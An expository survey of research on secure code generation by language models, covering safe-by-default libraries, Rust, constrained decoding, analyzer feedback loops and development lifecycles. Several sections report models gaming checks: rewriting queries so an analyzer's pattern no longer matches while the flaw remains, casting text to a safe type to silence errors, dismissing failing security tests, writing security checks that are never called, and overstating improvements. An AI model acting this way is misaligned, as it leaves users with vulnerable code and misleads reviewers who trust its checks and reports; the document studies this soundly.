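Kern writes in *Secure by Design at Google* (2024) that the company has nearly eliminated cross-site scripting and SQL injection in web applications built on its main internal frameworks. Kotowicz reported in July 2021 that Google had moved 130 services to Trusted Types and had seen no DOM-based cross-site scripting in them. Chrome had supported the feature for only about a year, so this was an early result. Kotowicz also examined flaws that Google's static analysis had missed and estimated that Trusted Types could have prevented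 at least 61% of them. The rest included bugs in the sanitizers, which a type can't detect.

The approach needs few specialists. Google's *High-Confidence, Scalable Secure Development* reports that about a dozen full-time security engineers do the ongoing work, supporting more than ten thousand developers. In the first months of enforcement, developers requested fewer than eight exceptions a week, while the company's central code repository received around 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript.

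All these figures come from Google, mostly from people who built the system. Google's developers also share one repository and one set of compilers, an unusual advantage that lets a central team impose a rule on everyone. A company without that control can have a static analyzer flag the banned calls, though developers may be able to ignore the warnings. The method has worked in at least one large project outside Google. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, with nearly a million lines of code, has enforced Trusted Types since January 2021. Static tools found 108 places that needed changing, and three quarters were trivial to fix.

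### Rust in Android

A programming language can remove a whole family of mistakes. The CERT standard for C tells programmers not to access memory that the program has already released. This is hard to obey in a large program, because one programmer may release memory that a colleague's code still uses. The Rust compiler keeps track of which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code like this:

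```rust
let msg = String::from("hello");
drop(msg);             // releases the memory
println!("{}", msg);   // rejected: msg is no longer available
```

Some low-level work, such as controlling hardware, requires operations that the compiler can't verify. Programmers have to put these in blocks marked `unsafe`, which reviewers can find easily.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, so Vander Stoep claims a more than thousandfold reduction.

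A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but chance can't explain much of this difference. Suppose Rust's true rate were 1.114 per million lines. Five million lines would then contain 5.57 flaws on average, and the probability of finding no more than one would be

e^−5.57 × (1 + 5.57) ≈ 0.025

Even at that pessimistic rate, Rust would have about 900 times fewer flaws per line than C and C++. A bigger problem with the comparison is that attackers and researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. More flaws will probably turn up in the Rust code, though hundreds of times more seems unlikely.

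About 200,000 lines of Android's Rust, or 4%, are in `unsafe` blocks. At the rate found in C, those lines would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Only one is known, a buffer overflow in an image library. It never reached a public release, and Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Vander Stoep suggests that the blocks have fewer flaws because programmers keep them small and review them more carefully, and because Rust still performs most of its checks inside them.

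Rust did not slow the developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and the team had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same engineers work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but the work was not assigned at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for projects that were easier to start afresh. The comparison also relies on Google's own figures.

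### Protection that programmers have to turn on

A library can contain good security functions and still leave most programs unprotected. In the Bonn password study by Naiakshina and colleagues, the Spring framework had built-in password storage, but programmers had to turn on its protection. Students using the other framework, JavaServer Faces (JSF), had to build the protection themselves.

| | Spring (optional protection) | JSF (manual protection) |
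|---|---|---|
| Not asked for security | 0 of 10 secure | 0 of 10 secure |
| Asked for security | 7 of 10 secure | 5 of 10 secure |

Spring's functions made no difference to students who weren't thinking about security, but may have helped those who were. Everyone who attempted secure storage with Spring scored 6 out of 7, while scores with JSF ranged from 2 to 6. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.20), but the groups were very small.

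The study didn't include a framework that hashes passwords automatically, so it can't show how much better a secure default would have done. It does show why one might be needed, since optional protection makes a secure solution easier to write but the programmer still has to notice that the task requires security.

### The same defaults with models

The best evidence that defaults also protect code written by models comes from a task about login tokens. A server signs a token with a secret key so that it can recognize the token later. The token includes the name of its signing algorithm, but a user can change that name, so the program should accept only the algorithm it expects. Failing to check signatures properly is CWE-347.

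Santos de Moura and colleagues found that working code for this task was vulnerable 73% of the time in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The vulnerable programs checked the signature with the right key but accepted any algorithm from the HMAC family. The Python library doesn't allow this omission:

```python
jwt.decode(token, key)                          # raises an error
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])    # works
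```

Almost every Python program named the algorithm, because code that left it out didn't run. This didn't require the models to understand signatures better in Python than in Go.

This kind of default should help a model at several stages, because it turns a security mistake into a functional one, which programmers and models are both much better at noticing. Public code that uses the Python library successfully has to name an algorithm, so a model that imitates the most common version learns the safe one. Training that rewards programs for passing functional tests no longer rewards the unsafe version, whereas code that is vulnerable to log injection passes every ordinary test. An agent that still forgets to name the algorithm gets an error message while it is working.

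The percentages may depend on very few tasks, like the benchmark's other results for single weakness classes. The flaw is also fairly mild here, because a forger would still need the secret key whichever HMAC algorithm the program accepted. But the difference between the languages is very large, and the researchers found its cause by reading the programs.

The same study suggests that models write safe code more often when the language makes it convenient. To prevent cross-site scripting, a program has to escape a username before putting it on a page. In Python and Go this takes one function call, while in C the model has to write the function itself. Google's small Flash models almost eliminated the flaw in Go and Python, but every working C program from Gemini 3.7 Flash had it.

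The tasks devoted to memory safety had the lowest conditional vulnerability rate for every model, so memory errors don't explain C's poor results in this benchmark. This is weak evidence about large projects, though, because a model writing a ten-line function has few chances to free memory that code elsewhere still needs.

Secure defaults could also prevent HTTP response splitting and log injection, the two weaknesses that nearly every model fails to avoid. If the function that sets a web header rejected line breaks, every program that used it would avoid response splitting, without retraining a model. A logger with a secure default would similarly prevent log injection.

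### Models writing Rust

Choosing Rust doesn't prevent mistakes that the compiler can't detect. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for programs that encrypt and decrypt data. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. The researchers' own analyzer reported vulnerabilities in 57% of the programs that compiled.

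A common mistake was to reuse a nonce, the number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. With AES-GCM, one of the two methods tested, reuse can let an attacker forge messages. Rust's type system checks that the nonce has the right length, but it can't tell whether the program has used it before:

```rust
let a = cipher.encrypt(nonce, first_message)?;
let b = cipher.encrypt(nonce, second_message)?;   // compiles, but unsafe
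```

A library could prevent nonce reuse by generating a new nonce inside `encrypt`, so that the caller never supplies one. The program's safety depends on the library's design as well as on the language.

The percentages are less reliable than they appear. Elsayed and colleagues generated ten programs for each of 24 combinations of model, method and prompt, but they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. The 240 programs are therefore closer to 24 independent attempts. The analyzer also counts a program as vulnerable if it stops when encryption fails, which is often harmless. Finally, the study didn't let the models revise their code in response to compiler errors, as a coding agent would.

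When a prompt first asked the models about the most important security requirement and how to generate nonces safely, only 6.7% of the resulting programs compiled, about a fifth of the rate for the plainest prompt. This result is consistent with the knowledge-action gap. Elsayed and colleagues note that models could answer the questions correctly and still fail to write a working, secure program.

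Models can also bypass Rust's protection by putting code in `unsafe` blocks. In *LLM4C2Rust* (2026), models translated C programs into Rust, with and without reference material retrieved for the task. GPT-4-Turbo's version of `split` had 114 unsafe lines without the material and one with it. For `cat`, the number fell from 35 to one. A count of unsafe lines doesn't show whether the translated program still works correctly.

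OpenAI's o3-mini often added a line forbidding unsafe code to its translations, but they were less reliable than GPT-4-Turbo's, and o3-mini overstated how much they improved safety. A team that wants such a ban should put it in build settings that the agent can't edit and rely on the compiler to check for unsafe code.

### Putting safe functions where the model will see them

Developers who can't change a library can still influence which functions a model uses. One of the Bochum tasks was to load a YAML file, which can let an attacker run code if the loader is unsafe. Among the working programs, 80% of those written in Python were vulnerable, compared with none of those in JavaScript.

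JavaScript's loader is safe by default, but this explains only part of the difference. The Python prompt had already imported the unsafe loader, and most programs used it. About one in five called `safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. The prompt therefore probably caused many of the failures, and a better one might prevent them. A developer could start the file like this:

```python
from yaml import safe_load
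from project.files import open_inside   # rejects paths outside the folder
```

Here `open_inside` stands for a helper that the team has written and tested. The model now only has to call the function it is given, instead of working out how to check a path.

Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. The idea is plausible because ready-made snippets helped the freelancers in Geierhaas and colleagues' study a lot, and models copied the unsafe archive example in the same benchmark. A missing function can lead to unsafe code. When the task was to evaluate an expression typed by a user, Python programs usually used the standard library's parser. JavaScript has no such parser, and models mostly used `eval`, which runs whatever the user typed as code.

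Putting safe functions in a model's context only makes safe code more likely, because the unsafe versions still compile unless they are banned, as they are in Safe Coding. At Google, when the compiler rejects a call, it also suggests a replacement where it can, and an agent could probably use that message as well as a programmer can. These suggestions matter most for a company's private types, which a model may never have seen in training.

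### Blocking tokens while the model writes

Constrained decoding is meant to stop a model from writing unsafe code. Before choosing each token, the software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1.

The database query used to explain SafeCoder shows why a ban alone isn't enough. The model gave the unsafe percent sign a probability of 0.6, the safe comma 0.1 and all other tokens 0.3. With the percent sign blocked, the comma's probability rises to

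0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25

The model would still write something else three times out of four, and much of that code might not work. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) therefore requires some phrases as well as forbidding others. One of its methods, constrained beam sampling, develops several partial programs at once and favours those that are likely and meet the requirements. The paper also introduces CodeGuard+, a benchmark that checks programs for both security and correctness.

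The method needs no fine-tuning, but it requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which users of a proprietary model often don't have. People also wrote the constraints by hand, so they had to know which weakness each task was likely to lead to. Some constraints made programs less likely to work. The evaluation used static analyzers to assess security.

A decoder that looks for phrases also has much less information than a compiler. It can block `innerHTML`, but it can't determine whether the text in a variable came from a sanitizer. It also can't easily correct a bad decision made twenty lines earlier. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* addresses this second problem by training a model to produce special tokens that let it edit its earlier code as it writes, and reports significantly fewer vulnerabilities.

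### Decisions that a type can't make

A `SafeHtml` value is safe to display in any application, but whether one user may read another's bank details depends on the application. Kern recommends having the framework apply a declared access policy to every request before application code sees it, so that a programmer can't forget the check in one place. Someone still has to decide what the policy should allow, and a program that enforces the wrong policy will compile without errors.

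Flaws in business logic are harder still to prevent. A type could stop a shop from accepting a negative quantity, but it can't determine whether customers should be able to use the same voucher twice. Wu and colleagues' agents almost never prevented server-side request forgery. A library could at least force the agent to supply a list of permitted addresses, though the agent might permit every address.

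Old code is the main practical obstacle. When Google introduces a check, it automatically exempts existing violations so that programs still compile, then removes those violations over time. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of its JavaScript files still had an exemption. Kern says the effort of converting an existing codebase ranges from modest to very significant, and Kotowicz described the move to Trusted Types as still largely manual. Around three quarters of the incompatible code needed only mechanical changes. Coding agents should be well suited to that work, since the compiler can check the result.

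Agents may also be more inclined than programmers to get around the types. Wang and colleagues at Google designed theirs to prevent accidents and don't expect them to withstand deliberate circumvention. In ordinary TypeScript, one line is enough:

```typescript
setInnerHtml(box, keyword as unknown as SafeHtml);
```

This tells the compiler to treat plain text as `SafeHtml`. A programmer would probably hesitate to write it, and a reviewer would notice how odd it looks. An agent whose only goal is to remove an error might write it without hesitation, and the change may not be read by anyone. Trusted Types provides a second defence, because the value is still plain text when it reaches the browser, which can reject it.

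Requiring a security engineer to approve every exception also works for agents, as long as agents can't approve their own requests. But Google's reviewers handled fewer than eight requests a week when people wrote the code. If agents made ten times as many changes and requested exceptions at the same rate, the same team could face up to 80 requests a week.

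## Static analyzers and test feedback

Safe types and libraries prevent mistakes only where they exist. Elsewhere, developers rely on static analyzers to find unsafe code and on tests to show where a program fails. A coding agent can use both while it works. Their feedback helps some models on some tasks, but many of the published gains shrink when researchers evaluate the code with something other than the analyzer that guided the repairs.

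### Tracing data from source to sink

This Python code looks up a user in a database:

```python
user_id = request.args["id"]                 # line 1: source
table = "users"                              # line 2
query = "SELECT * FROM " + table             # line 3
query = query + " WHERE id = " + user_id     # line 4
rows = db.execute(query)                     # line 5: sink
```

An analyzer comes with lists of sources, sinks and functions that clean data. Line 1 reads from a web request, a listed source, so the analyzer marks `user_id` as "tainted", meaning an attacker may control it. The text on lines 2 and 3 is fixed, so it stays clean. Line 4 adds `user_id` to the query, which makes the query tainted too. Line 5 sends the query to a sink, so the analyzer reports a possible SQL injection and lists the steps that led there. If the programmer passes `user_id` to `db.execute` separately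 from the query text, the text stays clean and the warning disappears.

Bandit and Semgrep mainly look for suspicious patterns in the code, while CodeQL stores the program in a database and follows data from one function to another, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used CodeQL to collect 105 vulnerabilities from real Java projects. The data stayed within one function in 35% of them, but it took more than three steps between functions in 21%, and the longest path had 34 steps.

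### False alarms and misses

Suppose the programmer adds a check before line 5:

```python
if user_id not in ALLOWED_IDS:
    raise ValueError("unknown user")
```

If the list of allowed ids is fixed, the code is now safe. An analyzer that follows assignments but ignores conditions will still raise a false alarm. Its developers could make it treat any check as a defence, but then it would miss the vulnerability in the header code, which checked for valid UTF-8 but let line breaks through.

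Analyzers often miss flaws because they can't trace the data's full path. If one program saves the id in a database and another reads it later, an analyzer that treats database values as safe finds no untrusted source. Treating all database values as unsafe would catch this flaw but also produce many warnings about harmless values.

Better analyzers make fewer errors, but none can avoid them all. Suppose line 5 runs only if some earlier calculation finishes. To determine whether an attacker can reach the sink, the analyzer would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. An analyzer that warned whenever it could not rule out an attack could in principle miss nothing, but it would raise so many false alarms that few people would read its output. Designers of practical tools therefore accept some false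 alarms and some misses.

False alarms and missed vulnerabilities can both be common. Wang and colleagues reviewed 89 CodeQL alerts by hand and found that 44.9% were real. They had configured CodeQL to catch as much as possible, so ordinary settings would probably produce a smaller share of false alarms. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection*, ran six analyzers on 27 C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining tools lowered this to between 30% and 69%, but the combinations also flagged more functions.

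### Getting programmers to act on warnings

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* The developers thought analyzers were useful in principle, but complained about false alarms and about warnings that didn't explain what was wrong or how to fix it.

The timing of warnings also matters, as *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes. Facebook first ran its analyzer, Infer, on the whole codebase and assigned the resulting bugs to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When it instead showed the warnings during code review, on the change that had caused them, developers fixed over 70%. The analyzer and its rate of false alarms were the same. During review, developers still remember the code and are already editing it. When a bug is reported later,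 someone first has to find the right developer, who then has to work out what the code does. Infer mostly looked for bugs such as null pointers and memory leaks, so the exact figure may not hold for injection flaws.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a company-wide drive in 2009 in which engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a Java analyzer and fixed only 640. Google later moved its checks into the compiler and code review. It also began to count a warning as a false alarm if developers chose not to act on it, even if it was technically correct. It aimed to keep such warnings below 10% in code review.

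### Returning warnings to a model

A model can receive a static analyzer's warnings before anyone reviews its code. In the usual loop, the model writes a program, the analyzer scans it, and the scaffold returns each warning with the line number and an explanation. The model revises the program, the analyzer scans it again, and ideally the scaffold reruns the functional tests. The loop ends when no warnings remain or the model has used up its attempts.

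*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khreishah and colleagues, 2024) uses an analyzer, Bandit, but doesn't show its warnings to the model. If Bandit finds a weakness, PromSec turns the program into a graph of its steps and the order in which they can run. A separate neural network edits the graph to remove weaknesses while keeping it similar to the original, and software converts it back into code. The language model then writes a prompt that could have produced the repaired code and generates the next version from that prompt.

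Within 20 rounds, this removed most of the weaknesses that Bandit had found in 100 programs. It took about 14 model queries and 71 seconds per program, compared with 127 queries and 649 seconds for a loop that put Bandit's findings into the prompt in several ways and kept the best result each time. Nazzal and colleagues also ran 20 repaired programs on random inputs, and all 20 behaved as they had before the repair.

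Later tests of PromSec were much less favourable. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure, but only 15.5% was both working and secure when the researchers combined several analyzers with functional tests. Lunghi and colleagues ran PromSec with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 73 Python tasks, and only one of the resulting programs worked. They had to train the graph network themselves, so their copy may be worse than the original. However, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) also found that PromSec and similar methods break working code.

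*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) adds a fuzzer, which runs a program on many altered inputs and looks for crashes. GPT-4o writes the program and also acts as the analyzer, naming weaknesses and suggesting repairs for up to four rounds. The fuzzer then tries 150 rounds of inputs and returns any that cause a crash.

Bandit flagged 44 of AutoSafeCoder's 121 programs, compared with 59 of plain GPT-4o's. This is fairer evidence than PromSec's results because Bandit had not guided the repairs. The fuzzer contributed little, finding crashes in five of the 65 programs it could process. Fuzzing is better suited to memory errors in C than to injection flaws in Python, since a flaw that lets an attacker forge a log entry, for example, doesn't crash the program. On a separate test of general programming, the share of programs that worked fell from 90.9% to 87.8%. The whole experiment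 took 45 minutes.

### Rules and tests the model writes itself

*SCGAgent* (Saul, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to teach a model as one might teach a junior developer. The model writes a draft and a set of functional tests, then predicts which weakness classes (CWEs) the task might involve. SCGAgent looks up handwritten rules for those classes, such as using `strtol` instead of `atoi` to convert text to a number in C. The model applies the relevant rules one at a time and reruns its tests after each change. If a test fails, the model decides whether the code or the test is wrong and rewrites the faulty one.

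On the 31 C tasks in CWEval, this worked well with Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not with other models. The table shows secure-and-working rates:

| Model | Plain prompt | Security reminder | SCGAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60.6% | 61.9% | 75.5% |
| o1 | 60.6% | 65.2% | 66.5% |
| o4-mini | 67.1% | 74.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 63.9% | 56.1% |

For o4-mini and GPT-4o, one sentence asking for secure code did better than the whole procedure. The likely reason is bad tests. Some of the tests that models wrote used the wrong file path, called libraries incorrectly or demanded things the task hadn't asked for. Saul and colleagues measured the effect by adding the parts of SCGAgent one at a time, using Sonnet:

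| Security guidance | If a test fails | Working rate | Secure-and-working rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No tests | 87.1% | 60.6% |
| Description of the weakness class | No tests | 87.1% | 59.1% |
| Rules | No tests | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| Rules | Revise the code | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Rules | Revise the code or the tests | 85.2% | 75.5% |

Giving the model a rule about what to do helped, but describing the weakness didn't. Requiring the code to pass faulty tests then removed most of the benefit, until the model could also replace the tests. Sonnet included the correct weakness class in its predictions only 45% of the time. Supplying that class along with the benchmark's own functional tests raised the share of code that was both secure and working to 84.9%.

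The number of model calls grows with the number of rules, because each rule requires at least one call to check whether it is relevant. If it is, a revision and up to three rounds of testing follow.

### An agent without security feedback

Patir and colleagues got a larger gain without any security feedback. They ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, where it could build and run its programs. The researchers ran the security tests only after the agent had finished.

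| Task | Setting | Working rate | Secure-and-working rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Single answer | 84.9% | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| Functions | Scaffold | 96.6% | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Web applications | Single answer | 52.6% | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Web applications | Scaffold | 58.2% | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Patir and colleagues attribute the gain to better software construction, meaning that the agent could assemble and run a complete program, but this explains only part of it. If the agent's working functions had been as vulnerable as before, the secure-and-working rate would have risen to 96.6% × (1 − 0.287), or about 69%. The remaining 23 points of the gain came from safer code. For applications, the gain was much smaller, and about half of it came from more programs working.

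As with the security reminder, the model must often have been able to write the safe version already. It may have noticed mistakes while rereading or running its code. But a scaffold also changes the instructions and the number of steps, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped.

Any test of an analyzer therefore needs a comparison with a model that revises its work without one. Lunghi and colleagues included such a comparison in their study of three models. Their own method, Steering, runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. They compared it with FDSP, which has the model repair the finished program using Bandit's report, and Self-Refine, a form of recursive criticism without an analyzer. The table shows the results for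 DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the 73 Python tasks:

| Method | Working rate | Secure-and-working rate | Working, with no alerts | Output tokens, relative to plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |

Without using an analyzer, Self-Refine came within three points of the best method, so revision itself may account for much of the benefit. Steering has the advantage of using less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine. No method made either of the two older Qwen models in the study significantly better at writing secure, working code. These models often broke the program when a repair required restructuring it.

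### Following the wrong warning

Programmers ignore many correct warnings, but models tend to obey incorrect ones. On BaxBench, the server has to accept connections from outside its own container so that the tests can reach it. Semgrep warns about this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")      # required by the task, but Semgrep warns
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")    # no warning, but the tests can't connect
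```

With Steering, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. DeepSeek's secure-and-working rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share of exploitable applications also fell, from 32% to 22%, partly because the attacks couldn't reach the server either.

A person who knew why the server needed that setting would probably dismiss the warning and might turn off the rule. The model's tendency to act on every warning helps only if most warnings deserve action. On the 73 Python tasks, the language model used as a judge rated between 39% and 52% of the working programs with an alert as safe. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before the model receives them.

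### Code that satisfies the checker

A model can also remove a warning without removing the flaw. Suppose a simple analyzer looks for SQL text joined to a variable with a plus sign. The model could rewrite the query like this:

```python
query = "".join(["SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ", user_id])
```

The code no longer contains the pattern that the analyzer flags, but the same attack still works. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the model keeps trying changes until the warning stops.

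The tool that guides the repairs shouldn't be the only one used to evaluate them. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are vulnerable and the analyzer detects 30 of them. The model revises those 30 until no warnings remain, but it repairs only 15 and hides the flaws in the other 15 from the analyzer. The analyzer now reports nothing, although 35 programs are still vulnerable, including the 20 it never detected. Because the model keeps revising until the warnings are gone, the analyzer would report nothing however many flaws remained.

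The same thing happened in real experiments. Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between analyzer-guided methods and the plain prompt on the 73 Python tasks. The share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share of secure, working programs rose significantly in only two. A language model judged security. It agreed with each of two human experts on about 73% of programs, and the experts agreed with each other on 66%. Its verdicts on individual programs are therefore uncertain, but the difference between 12 and two is hard to dismiss.

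Checking code with a second analyzer isn't necessarily an independent test. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had two small models repair their code using Bandit's findings, then checked it with Semgrep. The share that passed Semgrep rose from about a third to about 80%. But both tools have rules for many of the same common patterns, such as Python's `eval` function and unsafe shell commands, so they are likely to miss the same evasions. The repairs also roughly halved the share of programs that worked, and a broken program can easily pass both analyzers.

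Running attacks on the finished program is a better check, as long as the model hasn't used the same attacks to guide its repairs. Where analyzers detect almost nothing, such attacks may be the only useful feedback. On SecEvalPlus, a Python benchmark with security tests, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

### When repeated revision makes code worse

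Extra rounds of revision can introduce flaws as well as remove them. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) started with 24 small programs that already had proper defences and asked GPT-4o to revise them over ten rounds. Some requests were for new features or faster code, and others for better security. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the 96 revision chains had more Semgrep findings than at the start. The share was highest for new-feature requests, at 52.8%, but even for security requests it was 28.6%.

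These figures need caution because they count findings of every severity, and the rates for the four kinds of request average 41%, not 43.7%. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models and counted only high-severity and critical findings, 4% to 11% of the chains got worse. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) also found a net loss of security over ten rounds, and new flaws appeared even when the request was to improve security.

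An obvious safeguard is to reject any revision that adds a warning. With GPT-5-Nano, this kept the number of serious Semgrep findings from rising in any chain of revisions. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 look for weakened defences that Semgrep doesn't detect. It found more of these at the end than at the start in 20 of 96 chains with the safeguard, and in 12 of 96 without it.

They suggest that the model attempted larger changes because the code had passed the scan. The evidence for this is weak. A difference of 20 to 12 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12 in a simple comparison of the two shares), and the model changed almost the same number of lines either way. A safer conclusion is that the analyzer did nothing to prevent this kind of damage.

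In one example, a user asked the model to simplify some code, and the model deleted a function that validated input. The database query still kept input values separate from the SQL text, so Semgrep reported nothing. The program was arguably still safe from SQL injection, but it had lost a second line of defence. In another case, a user asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model added a way around a permission check, which is much more serious.

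Chen and colleagues addressed this by listing the functions, checks and query patterns that protect each program, then rejecting revisions that removed them. Together with functional tests, limits on the size of each change and the Semgrep check, this reduced the number of chains with hidden losses to two of 96. Regression tests that run old attacks against each new version would serve a similar purpose.

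### What the newest agents do with their tests

Current agents write and run many tests without being told to, but their tests rarely attack the program. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark of real vulnerabilities, secure solutions mostly took about as many steps as vulnerable ones from the same model. Adding a request for secure code raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that were both secure and working from 24.7% to 46.2%, and barely changed the share that worked. The agent evidently could have prevented many of the flaws, but ordinary testing hadn't led it to look for them.

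Finding a problem doesn't guarantee a repair either. The experts who examined failed attempts found that when Kimi K3's own tests exposed a security problem, it dismissed the test as too strict and left the code unfixed. SCGAgent needed to be able to reject bad tests, but an agent with that ability can also reject good ones. GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote security checks that the rest of the program never called. A reader skimming the code might mistake such a check for a working defence, but an attack on the running program would succeed.

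### Remembering the correction

A programmer will probably learn from a warning that keeps coming back, but a model does not retain the correction after the session ends. A model that avoids a flaw once may also introduce it another time. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent avoided the vulnerability at all three task sizes for only about 12% of the underlying flaws.

Software can store corrections for the model. When Chen and colleagues' system rejects a revision, it records a short lesson, such as not to delete functions that validate input, and adds it to later prompts. After a rejection, 53% of retries succeeded with these lessons and 23% without them. Like other standing instructions, the lessons help only if the model follows them.

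Training a model on analyzer-guided repairs, as in ProSec, makes corrections last longer. But if the analyzer misses a vulnerability in a repair, the model learns to prefer the vulnerable code, and that preference carries over to later projects.

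## Development processes, review and release checks

Analyzers and tests can detect unsafe code, but people still have to decide what the software must withstand, who checks it and when it is ready to release. A secure development lifecycle assigns these decisions in advance, so that security doesn't depend on one programmer remembering every rule.

### What a lifecycle adds

In Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, as Lipner and Howard describe it, each product team gets an adviser, known in the company as a "security buddy", from a central security team. The adviser stays with the project until release and helps the team set its security requirements, including the conditions the product must meet before it ships.

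During design, the team builds a threat model. It lists what the software has to protect, how outsiders can reach it and what they might do, then chooses a defence against each serious threat. For a server that logs incoming messages, part of the model might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What needs protecting? | The log, as a reliable record of events |
| How can an outsider reach it? | By sending the server a message |
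| What could go wrong? | A line break in the message creates a false entry |
| What will prevent it? | The logger escapes line breaks |
| How will the team check? | A security test sends a forged entry |

Writing down an unstated expectation makes it a requirement that programmers can implement and testers can check. Doing so might also help agents prevent information exposure and server-side request forgery, since preventing them depends on decisions that the specifications in Wu and colleagues' benchmark left out.

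Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the lifecycle, though this view was not based on measurement. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody can count the flaws that a good design prevented.

Two to six months before a product is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. It interviews the product team, re-examines bugs the product team had judged harmless, and checks whether newly reported attacks on similar software would work. For major releases, testers also try to break in. If they find many flaws, Lipner and Howard advise going back to the earlier step that should have caught them, since fixing only those flaws would leave others like them. Microsoft treats flaws that outsiders report after release in much the same way. One report might lead to a new analyzer rule or a review of a whole subsystem.

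The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more general version, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). It has four groups of practices: preparing the organization, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. The draft *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), released in December, adds practices for continuous improvement and for reliable software updates.

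### Microsoft's results

Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was too early to conclude that the lifecycle had made Microsoft's software safer, but they found the early results encouraging. The table compares products or periods before and after Microsoft introduced large parts of the lifecycle. A bulletin announces a security fix and may cover several vulnerabilities.

| Comparison | Period | Before | After | Fall |
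|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, serious bulletins | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, bulletins | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, vulnerabilities | First two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% |
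| Windows XP and Windows Vista, vulnerabilities | First year | 119–129 | 66 | 45–49% |

The bulletin counts come from a post by a Microsoft security engineer, who quotes an email from Bill Gates. The count over two and a half years comes from a year-end review by Microsoft (2005). Reported vulnerability counts for Windows XP differ. Computerworld gives 129, while the fixed and unfixed flaws add up to 119 in the figures from ITBusiness.ca and 122 in Microsoft's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*.

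Exchange had the largest percentage fall in bulletins but the weakest evidence. If each of its eight bulletins had been equally likely to come before or after the service pack, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The number of bulletins for SQL Server and Exchange might also have fallen without the new process, because researchers may already have found the easiest flaws in these older products.

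For Windows Server, the improvement looks smaller over a longer period. Microsoft (2005) reported 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year, compared with the 42% fall over two and a half years. Some flaws may have taken longer to find. The longer count may also include less serious flaws, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Other explanations for the fall

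Microsoft changed many things at once. In the post, the engineer credits training, threat modelling, code review and automated analysis, but also better compilers and safer memory management. No product team tried the process without the new tools, so the counts can't show how much each contributed.

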